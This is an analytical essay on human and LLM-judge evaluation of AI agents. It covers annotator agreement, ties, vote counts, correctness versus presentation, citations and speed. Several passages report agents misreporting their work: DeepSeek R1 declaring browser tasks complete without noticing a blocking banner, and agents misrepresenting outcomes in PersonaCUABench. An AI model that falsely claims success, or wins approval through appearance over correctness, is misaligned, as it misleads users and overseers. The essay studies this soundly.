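The question about side harms is worded in the opposite direction from its scale. Annotators read "Are there any side harms caused by Plan A?", followed by a definition about how well the plan *avoids* new harms. Under the researchers' rubric, a 5 means no meaningful side harms, but someone who answers the question as worded might give a 5 to a plan that would cause many. If 30% of annotators read the scale backwards, the fitted weight would shrink to about 40% of its true size, so a true weight of 0.22 would appear as about 0.09. The published form doesn't show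 whether the scale had labels that would have prevented this mistake. "How well does Plan A avoid causing new harm?" would be clearer.

### How the weights changed with the scenario

Li and colleagues also tested whether people's priorities depended on the situation. They used a topic model to describe each scenario as a mixture of ten topics, based on its words. They then fitted a separate regression for each attribute, letting that attribute's weight vary with the topic.

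| Attribute | Largest topic effect | Smallest significant topic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Cloud energy, +0.40 | Community platforms, +0.12 |
| Likelihood of success | Responsible AI platforms, +0.36 | Community platforms, +0.13 |
| Communication | Access provisioning, +0.31 | Social media, −0.12 |
| Autonomy | Mental health support, +0.26 | Community platforms, +0.05 |
| Long-term resolution | Access provisioning, +0.26 | Cloud energy, +0.05 |
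| Speed | Urban routing, +0.24 | Online gaming, +0.04 |

Comprehensiveness and side harms had no significant topic effects. Several of the topic effects on other criteria are easy to understand. A fault in traffic routing may call for a quick response, and someone using a mental health service has good reason to want a say in what happens next. Communication had a negative topic effect in social media scenarios, perhaps because posting about a mistake can spread it further.

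Focus had a positive effect in all ten topics, but it can't be more important than average in all of them. A scenario's topic weights normally add up to one, so the ten effects probably also include some of the general importance of focus. The differences between topics are therefore more informative than the sign of any one effect.

Likelihood of success had a positive effect in nine topics, although its coefficient in the main regression was close to zero. The topic regressions took one attribute at a time, while the main regression included all eight. Plans that looked more likely to succeed may have won more often, and the main regression may have assigned their advantage to overlapping scores such as focus. The paper doesn't report enough of the topic regressions to confirm this.

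A reward model that uses the same criteria weights for every task won't suit them all. One trained on traffic emergencies might favour speed too much when scoring an agent that handles medical records.

### How often people agree

The kappa of 0.15 for the plans comes from only 130 pairs that two people rated. For a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.32, so the true agreement could be anywhere from chance level to fair.

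Very different groups of annotators can have the same kappa. If each plan is equally likely to be the more popular one, and a share *p* of people prefer the more popular plan in every pair, then kappa equals (2p − 1)². A kappa of 0.15 then means that *p* is about 69%. But kappa would also be 0.15 if everyone agreed on 15% of the pairs and people were evenly split on the rest. In the first case, a majority of five annotators would pick the more popular plan about 83% of the time, while in the second, adding annotators would not help on most pairs.

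Agreement can be much higher. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two people independently compared 291 pairs of tool-using runs, using a separate scoring guide for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 0.86 |
| Handling missing or irrelevant tools | 80 | 0.81 |
| Recovering from errors | 80 | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | 80 | 0.71 |

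If annotators chose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 86% of pairs. The guides listed specific faults to look for. For example, a planning run received the lowest score if the agent claimed to have used a tool it had never called.

These pairs had also been filtered before anyone measured human agreement. A panel of three language models scored the runs, the researchers discarded cases that remained ambiguous after a review, and a further model check had to confirm which run was better. This filtering left in some close pairs but removed many of the hardest cases. The results show that people can agree about agent runs when the criteria are explicit and the difference is fairly clear, but they don't separate the effect of the guides from that of the filtering.

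### BrowserArena and the effect of ties

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on tasks submitted by members of the public, whom they recruited online. They asked for tasks that required clicking through websites, such as comparing bus fares. The platform gave each task to two of five models, chosen at random, which both controlled a browser through the same software. The person who submitted the task saw the two answers with an animation of every step, marked which steps had gone wrong, and then voted for the left agent, the right agent or a tie. The researchers ignored votes that both agents were bad because they wanted to measure partial progress.

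After excluding invalid responses and those lost to technical faults, the researchers had 109 votes from 98 people. The five models form ten pairs, which leaves an average of only about 11 votes per pair. DeepSeek R1 came first, although it was the only model that could not see screenshots.

The researchers then collected 165 judgments on 25 of the tasks from new annotators, who saw the same records and took an average of 57 seconds per task.

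| Measure | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| New annotators' majority matches the owner's vote | 63.2% | 100% |
| New annotators agree with each other | 57.6% | 83% |

Anupam and colleagues conclude that annotators mostly rank the agents in the same order but differ in how large a gap they need before naming a winner. When one run is only slightly better, some annotators pick it and others call a tie.

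Annotators vary in how readily they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one person never declared a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. A person's standards can also shift while their ranking stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.26 million votes on pairs of chatbots that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among voters followed over time. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. The share of ordinary ties did not change either, so the study supports the idea that annotators' thresholds can move but doesn't test the threshold for ties.

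Removing ties can also raise agreement because it discards most of the judgments on close tasks. Suppose ten annotators judge the same ten tasks. On five tasks, all ten pick the same agent. On the other five, eight declare a tie, one picks the left agent and one picks the right. Two annotators chosen at random agree 81% of the time when ties count. Without ties, the figure rises to 98%, even though the two annotators who picked a winner on each close task disagreed.

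The perfect match with the task owners is also based on few tasks. The calculation probably left out some of the 25 tasks, perhaps because the new annotators had no clear majority on them, since 63.2% matches 12 out of 19 but no whole number out of 25. Even with all 25 tasks, a true agreement rate of 89% would produce a perfect score about one time in twenty.

Anupam and colleagues gave the same tasks to two models that can read images and compared their verdicts with the owners' votes. GPT-4o matched the owners on 68% of tasks and o4-mini on 58%, while the majority vote of the new human annotators matched on 63.2% under the same rules. The researchers describe a sizable gap between the models and people, but that gap appears only when the human figure excludes ties and the model figures include them. All three percentages also fit a sample of 19 tasks, with 13, 11 and 12 matches respectively,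 so each model may differ from the human majority by only one task.

The format in which the judge received the run made a larger difference. GPT-4o matched 79% of the owners' votes when it read only the text record. With only the animation, it matched 48% and reported higher confidence. Both judges are well behind current models, so the exact figures have little bearing on current judges. The test is still worth repeating with newer models, because a judge may report high confidence even when a recording leaves out something the judge needs.

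### Different values, or a different problem?

The lack of a tie option may explain part of the low agreement on plans. Li and colleagues made annotators choose A or B even when they saw no real difference. But ties would have to be very common to explain all of the low agreement. If annotators guessed whenever they saw no difference and otherwise agreed 83% of the time, as in BrowserArena, they would have had to guess on about 77% of the pairs to bring overall agreement down to the 57.5% estimated for the plans.

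Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different values, and the design of their study makes this likely. They instructed GPT-4.1 to write scenarios with no single best solution, in which every option had a drawback, and they told annotators that there was no correct answer. Thoughtful people should disagree about such cases, so the kappa may be lower than it would be for everyday accidents, such as a deleted file with a recent backup.

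Research on chat answers also suggests that carelessness explains only part of the disagreement between annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces such disagreements to causes including formatting, personal taste and refusals to answer.

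But annotators can also disagree without making an error or holding different values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the material, the task design and the annotators, and notes that they can interact. If the instructions don't specify whether speed matters, some annotators will assume that it does. Their votes will then seem to reflect different values, although one more sentence in the instructions might have prevented the disagreement.

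Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. In a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, a person gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded versions of the same request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

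The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had changed their rating of identical content by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had a genuine but unsettled preference in only one. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these figures don't show how common such answers are overall. Scoring a greeting out of 100 is also an odder task than choosing between two recovery plans, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

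Inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which is evidence against the suggestion that they were simply inattentive. The inconsistency was also systematic. In ratings of harmful requests, the less consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not correct this error, because it leans in one direction.

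Asking the same person twice is the most direct way to separate noise from differences between people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of personal preferences about robot behaviour, repeats scenarios with the same scene, question and options. It treats differences between people as preferences, and changes in one person's answers as noise. In the robot-arm study by Lyu and colleagues, people watching plain videos repeated their earlier choice 79% of the time. Two people with identical values and that level of noise would also agree about 79% of the time. Li and colleagues report no such repeats for their plan annotators, who agreed 57.5% of the time. If those annotators had been equally consistent, noise alone could not explain agreement that low, but if they had repeated only 60% of their own choices, differences in values would explain little of the disagreement.

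Repeats can also miss errors because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who misunderstands a criterion in the same way every time will look perfectly consistent. The attribute scores could help. For the 130 pairs that two people rated, researchers could check whether people who chose different plans had also scored them differently. If both thought plan A was faster but less thorough and still chose different plans, they probably had different priorities. If one scored A as faster and the other scored B as faster, they had read the plans differently, or at least one had hurried. The paper doesn't report this comparison, which would need no new annotators.

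Different values probably explain some of the disagreement about plans, but nobody has measured how much. This matters to developers because each cause of disagreement has a different remedy. Differences in values are a reason to let users set their own priorities, as Li and colleagues propose. Unclear instructions need rewriting, and random error can be reduced by collecting more votes.

### How many votes it takes

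In the BackBench test, annotators preferred the rubric system to the base agent in an estimated 61% of comparisons. Researchers planning a similar test might want an 80% chance of detecting such a preference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent votes they need is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.61 × 0.39)]² / (0.61 − 0.5)² ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Correcting for the fact that votes are whole numbers raises the total to about 170 votes, and closer contests need far more.

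| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 67% | about 70 |
| 61% | about 170 |
| 57% | about 410 |
| 55% | about 800 |

The 300 BackBench votes come to about 100 for each of the three pairings if the researchers spread them evenly. With 100 votes, a test of one pairing would detect a 61% preference only a little more than half the time. The Bradley–Terry model detects differences more reliably because it also uses each system's results against the third system. With equal sampling, this indirect evidence is equivalent to roughly 50 extra votes per pairing. That helps explain why the researchers could detect the rubric system's advantage but not a clear difference between the top two systems, where one had an estimated 57% win rate against the other.

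If 30% of annotators choose at random, a true preference of 61% appears as 57.7%, and the number of votes needed doubles to about 340.

Several votes on the same two runs are also less informative than the same number of votes on different runs, because they all reflect whatever luck the agents had on that attempt. With *m* votes per pair of runs and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same pair, the total number of votes needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For two votes per pair and a correlation of 0.15, it rises from 170 to about 195. If annotators always agreed, it would rise to 340, because the second vote on each pair would add nothing. Researchers who want to rank agents should therefore spend their budget on new runs when agreement is high, but when it is low, a second vote on the same pair is almost as informative as a vote on a new one.

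## Task completion: correct work and work that looks complete

In the plan study by Li and colleagues, no agent carried out the plans, so people could only guess which ones would succeed. Votes on finished runs are a better test of how much success matters to voters, but the results from two large collections seem to conflict. On *Computer Agent Arena*, where people watch agents operate a desktop, the agents that complete the most tasks also get the most votes. On DSArena, where people compare long data analyses, charts, tables and running time all predict the winner, and voters often choose the less correct report when it has better charts. Much of the difference probably comes from how easily voters can see whether the work succeeded.

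### Desktop tasks that people watch

A user of *Computer Agent Arena* chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop with files and web pages, and types a request. Two agents attempt the task at the same time, with at most 50 steps each. The user watches the two replays side by side, picks a winner or declares a tie, and labels each run correct, partially correct or wrong. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 3,418 votes from members of the public and paid participants, and kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 users after removing invalid submissions and the weakest agents.

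| Agent | Rating | Runs that users marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

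Across the 12 agents, an agent's rating and the share of its runs that are correct correlate at about 0.98. An agent's rating is about 70 points higher, on average, for every ten percentage points more of its runs that are correct. A 70-point lead is enough to win about 60% of comparisons.

The researchers conclude that correctness is the main influence on votes. The table supports this, but the same person cast the vote and judged correctness, so someone who liked a run may have been more willing to call it correct. A check on 100 runs suggests that the labels reflect more than personal taste. Three annotators labelled these runs independently, and their agreement on correctness was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. However, all three could have missed the same hidden mistake.

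The table compares agents rather than individual votes. A more direct test would measure how often voters preferred the correct run when the other run was wrong. The paper doesn't give that figure, but its data are public, so other researchers could calculate it.

When users marked both runs correct, they showed no consistent preference for the shorter or faster one. On average, the preferred run took only 1.15 fewer steps and 1.93 seconds less.

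Other habits may have helped. The agents could pause to ask the user a question, and runs with one or two questions won more often than runs with none or many. Agents also won more often when more steps of their written reasoning contained words such as "retry", "mistake" or "adjust", which the researchers took as signs of self-correction. Agents that repeated nearly identical actions won less often.

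The paper states that interaction and self-correction attract votes even when task completion is comparable. But its published analyses group runs by the number of questions and agents by their habits, without holding correctness fixed. Claude Sonnet 4 asked useful questions, but it was also one of the most successful agents, so its questions may not explain its votes.

Counting words is also a crude way to detect self-correction. In one published run, UI-TARS-1.5 tried to put a password on a PDF but kept typing into an inactive box. Its reasoning included the phrase "repeating the same mistake over and over again", which would have counted as self-correction, but it then typed the password again. It lost to an agent that finished the task.

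### Do the ranking reversals show that voters ignore success?

Some agents that do well on fixed benchmarks rank lower with human voters. UI-TARS-1.5 scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with scripted checks, and on two sets of web tasks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. But voters on *Computer Agent Arena* rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48 points higher, which gives it about a 57% chance of winning a comparison between the two.

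This reversal is more likely to come from the tasks than from voters rewarding something other than success, since users also marked slightly more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs correct. The researchers found that only 20.7% of 1,000 user requests resembled OSWorld's tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on those.

The gap is larger for CoAct-1, an agent that writes code and calls tools as well as clicking. It completed 60.1% of tasks on a revised version of OSWorld, but users marked only 41.8% of its runs correct. The researchers found that it often chose the wrong tool for everyday requests. These errors did not appear in the replay, so users could see that something was missing from the result but not why.

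### Data analyses that people read

Users of DSArena have a harder job because they have to compare long reports from two agents on tasks such as a survival analysis or a model of house prices. They could tick one or more reasons for their vote, which show what they think they are rewarding. Among the 1,751 votes with a recorded reason, users ticked "More complete" in 60.9%, "More accurate" in 48.5%, "Better charts" in 31.8%, "Better report" in 23.8%, "Better code" in 18.2% and "Faster" in 11.1%.

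A report may be rated more complete because it contains useful extra work. In a task on health spending, the winning analysis got credit for fitting a separate model for each country instead of a single model for all countries. But a report with more sections will also seem more complete to someone who doesn't check what is in them. Similarly, a tick for "More accurate" shows what the user believed, because nobody compared the reports with a known answer.

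Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of each run and tested which ones predicted the vote. For each feature, they calculated the difference between analyses A and B as

z = [log(1 + q_A) − log(1 + q_B)] / s

Here *q* is the amount of the feature, such as minutes or charts, and *s* is the standard deviation of the log differences across all votes. Because of the logarithm, 20 minutes against 10 counts about as much as 10 against 5. The regression predicts the vote from all nine differences, the general strength of each agent and any preference for position A. An odds ratio above 1 means that having more of a feature is associated with winning when the other features are equal.

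| Feature | How often the run with more of it won | Odds ratio with all nine features (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.68 (1.36 to 2.14) |
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.59 (1.29 to 1.99) |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.58 (1.34 to 1.91) |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.24 (1.01 to 1.57) |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.08 (0.74 to 1.55) |
| Model turns | 62.4% | 0.99 (0.67 to 1.48) |
| Tokens | 49.7% | 0.94 (0.66 to 1.32) |
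| Words | 68.3% | 0.81 (0.52 to 1.26) |
| Pages | 50.4% | 0.73 (0.45 to 1.14) |

If two analyses are otherwise evenly matched, one that ran one standard deviation longer has about a 61% chance of winning, and one with one standard deviation more figures has about a 63% chance. Longer reports often win in the raw counts, but this advantage disappears once the regression controls for the other features, probably because longer reports also tend to contain more tables and come from longer runs.

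People may have preferred longer runs because an agent that works for 20 minutes can test more models and catch more of its own errors than one that stops after five. The regression has no measure of correctness, so it can't show whether the extra time, charts and tables improved the analysis or only made it look thorough.

Some users stopped the slower run after the other had finished, and 80.6% of those stops came within ten minutes. If these users then left without voting, the votes come disproportionately from people who were willing to wait.

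### When charts and correctness conflict

Sun and colleagues had three LLM judges vote on 500 of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users on 66.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%. If users and judges chose each side equally often, kappa would be about 0.33. The disagreements also changed the order of the agents, and the correlation between each judge's ranking and the users' ranking was between 0.46 and 0.64.

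The judges' explanations stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. The users seemed to care more about presentation. In this sample, the users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of pairs, compared with 56.7% on average for the judges. They chose the report with more pages in 68.9% of pairs, compared with 57.6% on average for the judges.

These gaps may overstate how much users and LLM judges differ in their preference for charts. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the report with more figures only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time. A random sample of 500 pairs would almost never differ from the full set by this much, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The sample may have been unusual, or the researchers may have measured the features differently.

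In 37 of the 500 pairs, all three judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. These pairs provide a smaller but more direct test of whether good presentation can outweigh correctness.

| Who voted | Chose the more correct report |
|---|---|
| Users | 15 of 37 (40.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25 of 37 (67.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 of 37 (78.4%) |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 29 of 37 (78.4%) |

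One disputed analysis used data that followed people until some event happened to them. All three judges preferred GPT-5.6 Terra's report, while the user preferred the rival report, which had stronger charts. Two of the judges praised Terra's report because it accounted for people who had left the study before the event and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Both points can change a study's conclusion, but a reader without statistical training would be unlikely to notice either.

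With only 37 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the users runs from about 26% to 57%. They may have preferred the less correct reports, or correctness may have had no effect on their votes in these pairs.

The LLM judges also decided which report was "correct". Sun and colleagues didn't ask a statistician or check the reports against known answers, so when a judge voted for the more correct report, it was partly agreeing with its own assessment. Where all three judges were wrong about the statistics, a user who disagreed with them may have been right. Even so, each judge voted for the report it assessed as less correct in at least eight of the 37 pairs.

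Such conflicts made up about 7% of the sample. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted only cases where all three judges agreed about both figures and correctness.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A preference for charts is partly reasonable because a chart usually contains some information, but an irrelevant citation only appears to support its claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from chat models that can search the web. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win.

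For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. In their Bradley–Terry analysis, the coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. On the study's scale, a one-unit advantage in either number raises a response's chance of being preferred in an otherwise even comparison to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

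Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users. They note that their evidence is correlational. An answer that makes more claims has more chances to include irrelevant citations, and users may have liked it for its detail. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were close to the topic or supported a slightly different claim, so a reader could easily miss the mismatch even after opening the link.

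*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which some answers carried random citations. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). When they checked random citations, they did not trust the answer detectably more than one without citations. Readers therefore seem to take citations as a sign of quality mainly when they don't open them. But the participants who checked may already have been suspicious, so checking may not explain all of their lower trust.

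These studies used chat answers, and an agent's execution log takes far more effort to check than a link.

In Miroyan and colleagues' study, three human experts reviewed 100 of the search comparisons and matched the original user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties. Judging data analyses is a different task, but an LLM judge's match rate of about two thirds may be near what another person would achieve, and doesn't by itself show that the judge is poor.

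### Agents that announce success

An agent's statement that it has finished is another sign of success that takes no effort to produce. Anupam and colleagues tested this indirectly with 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. They had o4-mini read the records and note whether each agent had detected the banner, closed it and declared the task complete.

DeepSeek R1, which could not see screenshots, never detected the banner. It still declared 53.75% of the tasks complete. The next highest rate was o4-mini's, at 23.75%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the banner every time and declared only 2.5% of the tasks complete.

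Anupam and colleagues describe R1 as consistently misleading users about closing the banner. This differs slightly from the figures, in which R1 claimed to have completed tasks without noticing an obstacle. R1 also received the page's contents as text, so it may have been able to read headlines behind the banner, and some of its claims may have been true. The researchers recorded the agents' claims but did not check the answers.

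Confident reports might have helped R1 reach first place on BrowserArena, but nobody voted on the BBC tasks. Showing people the same run twice, once with a confident final message and once with a cautious one, would test this directly.

People can also be satisfied, with good reason, with a run that a benchmark counts as a failure. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), language models play users with different personalities and rate the agent's work. In 138 of the 343 cases in one class of failures, the agent had correctly stopped because the user asked it to. The simulated users judged 62% of those tasks done, but the benchmark counted them as incomplete because it compared each result with the original instruction. Other failed tasks seemed done because the agent had misrepresented the outcome. A satisfaction score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of case, although an agent deserves credit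 only for the first.

### When a voter can see success

In the desktop task with the PDF, the user had asked the agent to check the encryption by reopening the file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved the file, closed it and reopened it, and a password prompt appeared on the screen. The user could see that the task had succeeded without trusting the agent's report or knowing anything about encryption.

Web applications are also fairly easy to judge, because a voter can try them. *WebCraftBench* (2026) compares automated scores for generated applications with human votes, and the two agreed on 168 of 197 pairs. Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score, they disagreed only once. In that pair, the voter chose a polished-looking application that crashed during its main function over a plainer one that worked. Six additional annotators had reviewed the votes before the comparison, and this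 one was kept. The voter may not have reached the crash, or may have cared more about the design.

Appearance can also be part of the task. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) has coding agents build browser games and collects votes from players. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra tied on tests of whether their games worked, but GPT-6 Astra's score from the votes was more than twice as high. The best and worst agents were less than 15 points apart on these tests but more than 40 points apart in human preference. The votes are not necessarily mistakes, because a game that works but looks dull has failed at part of its purpose. In a survival analysis, by contrast, attractive charts can't make up for a wrong conclusion.

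A simple model shows how much visibility matters. Suppose that only one of two runs succeeded, and that a voter who notices the failure always picks the successful run. If *v* is the chance of noticing, and *a* is the chance that the failed run looks better to someone who doesn't notice, then

P(successful run wins) = v + (1 − v)(1 − a)

Suppose everyone who notices the failure votes for the successful run, and 60% of those who miss it vote for the failed run. If 90% of voters notice, the successful run gets 94% of the votes. If 20% notice, it gets 52%, and if 10% notice, it gets 46%. In this example, the failed run wins a majority whenever fewer than one voter in six notices the failure.

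The two platforms fit this pattern. Replays of desktop tasks often end with the result on the screen, so voters can notice many failures. The faults that the LLM judges found in data analyses were in the choice of method, so a user would have to understand the method and check it to notice them. If users skim for the key findings, as Sun and colleagues suggest, charts would also make those findings easier to spot.

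Visibility is unlikely to be the only difference. The desktop agents in the table often plainly failed, while the data agents had passed a screening test that required valid reports. As agents improve, obvious failures become rarer, and more votes will depend on small errors or taste. The close link between correctness and votes on *Computer Agent Arena* may therefore be weaker for newer agents, even on the same kinds of task.

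### When both runs fail

Users of *Computer Agent Arena* marked about a third of all runs correct. If the two results in each pair were independent, neither run would be fully correct in about 45% of pairs, and the share would be higher if some tasks were hard for every agent. But only about 33% of votes were ties, including votes that both runs were bad. So in at least one in eight comparisons, users probably picked a winner even though neither agent had fully completed the task.

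The researchers conclude from 100 selected cases that users give credit for understanding the request, making partial progress and trying to recover from errors. In one example, a user wanted every "challenges" in a document changed to "difficulties", with the changed words highlighted in red. Both agents opened the find-and-replace window and typed in the two words. OpenAI's o3 then spent most of its 50 steps repeatedly opening the formatting window and accepting a pale pink. OpenAI's Computer-Use Preview entered the exact values for pure red and stopped after 39 steps. The user labelled both runs partially correct and preferred Computer-Use Preview's.

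Neither published list of actions includes a click on "Replace All", so both documents probably still contained every instance of "challenges". The winner had only prepared the change more neatly. That may help a developer who wants to know which agent is closer to succeeding, but it barely helps the person who needs the document. Under the BackBench rules, incomplete attempts don't count, so the two runs would be tied and the faster one would win.

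Annotators can also mistake activity for progress. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) describes two failed attempts to change the theme of GIMP, an image editor. Both reached the right settings window and went wrong at the same step, and further actions brought the task no closer to completion. An annotator who rewards persistence might still prefer the attempt with more of these actions.

How a run begins may shape votes as much as how it ends. *Computer Agent Arena* reports a test in which three annotators voted again on 100 pairs of runs, cut to their first 15 steps. The new ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.71 with the original, although the annotators could not see how the longer runs ended. This may be because good early steps predict success or because voters judge agents by their manner, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

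Whether partial progress deserves credit depends on the task. An agent that finds eight of ten bus fares has done most of the job, and the user can look up the other two. But an agent that withdraws only three of six invitations to a cancelled meeting leaves three colleagues who will still turn up. The user can quickly contact them if the agent reports which invitations remain, but has no reason to check if it reports only that the meeting is cancelled.

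## Speed: time, steps and interruptions

In one BackBench comparison, both agents tried to correct a mistaken message by sending a second one that told the recipient to disregard the first, but neither said what to do instead. The annotator chose agent A "only because it technically completed the task faster". It finished at 0:13 in the video, and the other agent finished at 0:19.

The annotator followed Li and colleagues' instructions, which made speed the tiebreaker when two agents achieved exactly the same outcomes. The annotator had to decide whether the outcomes were the same. The annotator also pointed out that both repairs were incomplete, which probably mattered more to the recipient than six seconds, but the vote records only a win for agent A.

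Another annotator preferred an agent because it "was faster and checked its fix", although under the tiebreaker rule speed can count only if checking does not count.

People don't always prefer the faster agent. Speed had the largest positive weight when people compared written plans, but DSArena users tended to prefer the run that took longer. "Speed" can also mean several different quantities.

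### Time, steps, tool calls and messages

Elapsed time is how long the user waits. A step is one cycle in which the agent looks at the current state, decides what to do and acts. A tool call is a request to another program, such as a search or a booking. A message to the user takes up some of their attention. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and the recording format affects which ones an annotator can see.

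| Measure | Visible in a video? | Visible in a transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Yes, if the video is uncut and plays at its original speed | Only if it includes timestamps |
| Steps | Only those that visibly change the screen | Yes |
| Tool calls | Only those that appear on the screen | Yes, if it includes background activity |
| Messages to the user | Yes, if the conversation is on the screen | Yes |

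Step counts are a poor guide to elapsed time. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed two desktop agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks. S2 took 50 steps and over 40 minutes to set up a user account with restricted access. GTA1 took 54 steps but almost twice as long, mainly because it drafts several possible actions at each step and has a model choose between them. Steps also tend to get slower during a run because the agent sends the model a longer history each time, and a late step can take three times as long as an early one.

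Clicking and typing took less than 2% of the time for both S2 and GTA1. Planning took 53% of S2's time and 75% of GTA1's, and most of the rest went to model calls that reviewed the last action or chose the next one. An uncut video of a run would show a still screen most of the time, so researchers have good reason to cut the pauses or speed up the recording.

The BackBench times may come from shortened videos. Li and colleagues report that each system took 16 hours to work through the 50 tasks on a single virtual machine, or about 19 minutes per task. Some of that time probably went on setting up the desktop and, for two systems, choosing a plan. A 13-second run is possible but would be unusually short.

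Cutting the pauses from the videos can make the slower agent look faster. Suppose agent A takes five steps and thinks for 40 seconds before each, while agent B takes seven steps and thinks for 10 seconds before each. If their visible actions last 13 and 19 seconds, A looks faster in the edited videos, even though it took 213 seconds in total and B took 89.

Speeding up both videos equally doesn't change which one is longer, but viewers must work out the real times. *Time and video speed perception* notes that a five-second clip at double speed shows ten seconds of events. It is unclear whether people make this correction. Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, found that viewers usually underestimated a clip's speed, by 2% to 32% on average depending on its content. Their speed estimates did not correlate with their duration estimates.

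Playback speed doesn't always distort people's sense of time. In three experiments reported in *As time passes by* (Nyman, Karlsson and Antfolk, 2017), it had no main effect when participants had to produce an interval of time. The effect could differ for desktop recordings, because a still screen looks the same at any speed.

An LLM judge may have no information about time. Li and colleagues asked one to score how quickly each agent contained the harm, separately from how efficiently the agent worked. But the summaries given to the judge had no field for times, so it could usually count steps but not tell how long they took.

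### How many steps a task needs

Annotators can more easily judge whether an agent was slow if they know roughly how much work the task requires. For OSWorld-Human, two computer science students worked out the fewest actions a typical user would need for each of 369 desktop tasks. They tested the actions by carrying them out, and checked each other's results. The average number of actions per task varied by application, from 2.8 in an image editor to 13.2 in a spreadsheet.

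Agents sometimes took far longer than a person would. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues estimate should take a person under 30 seconds. GTA1 used all 100 permitted steps trying to make Bing the default search engine and failed. It spent 72 of those steps in loops, often because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that even the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They calculated these figures by dividing the best agent's success rate of 41.4% by its two efficiency scores, 15.6% and 9.6%. The lower score comes from a stricter standard, which counts several actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same screenshot. The formula for both scores is

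Score = (1/n) × Σ r × (h / a) × (1 − f / S)

The sum runs over all *n* tasks. For each task, *r* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, *h* is the minimum number of human steps, and *a* is the number of steps the agent took. The last term reduces the total according to *f*, the average number of steps on failed tasks, and *S*, the step limit.

The published ratios don't measure the length of successful runs alone, because the score also includes a penalty for failed tasks. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks, each in twice the necessary steps, and uses an average of 25 of the 50 allowed steps on the tasks it fails. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. The ratio of its success rate to its score is then 4, although its successful runs were only twice as long as necessary. The agents are also well behind current ones, and the best used Gemini 2.5.

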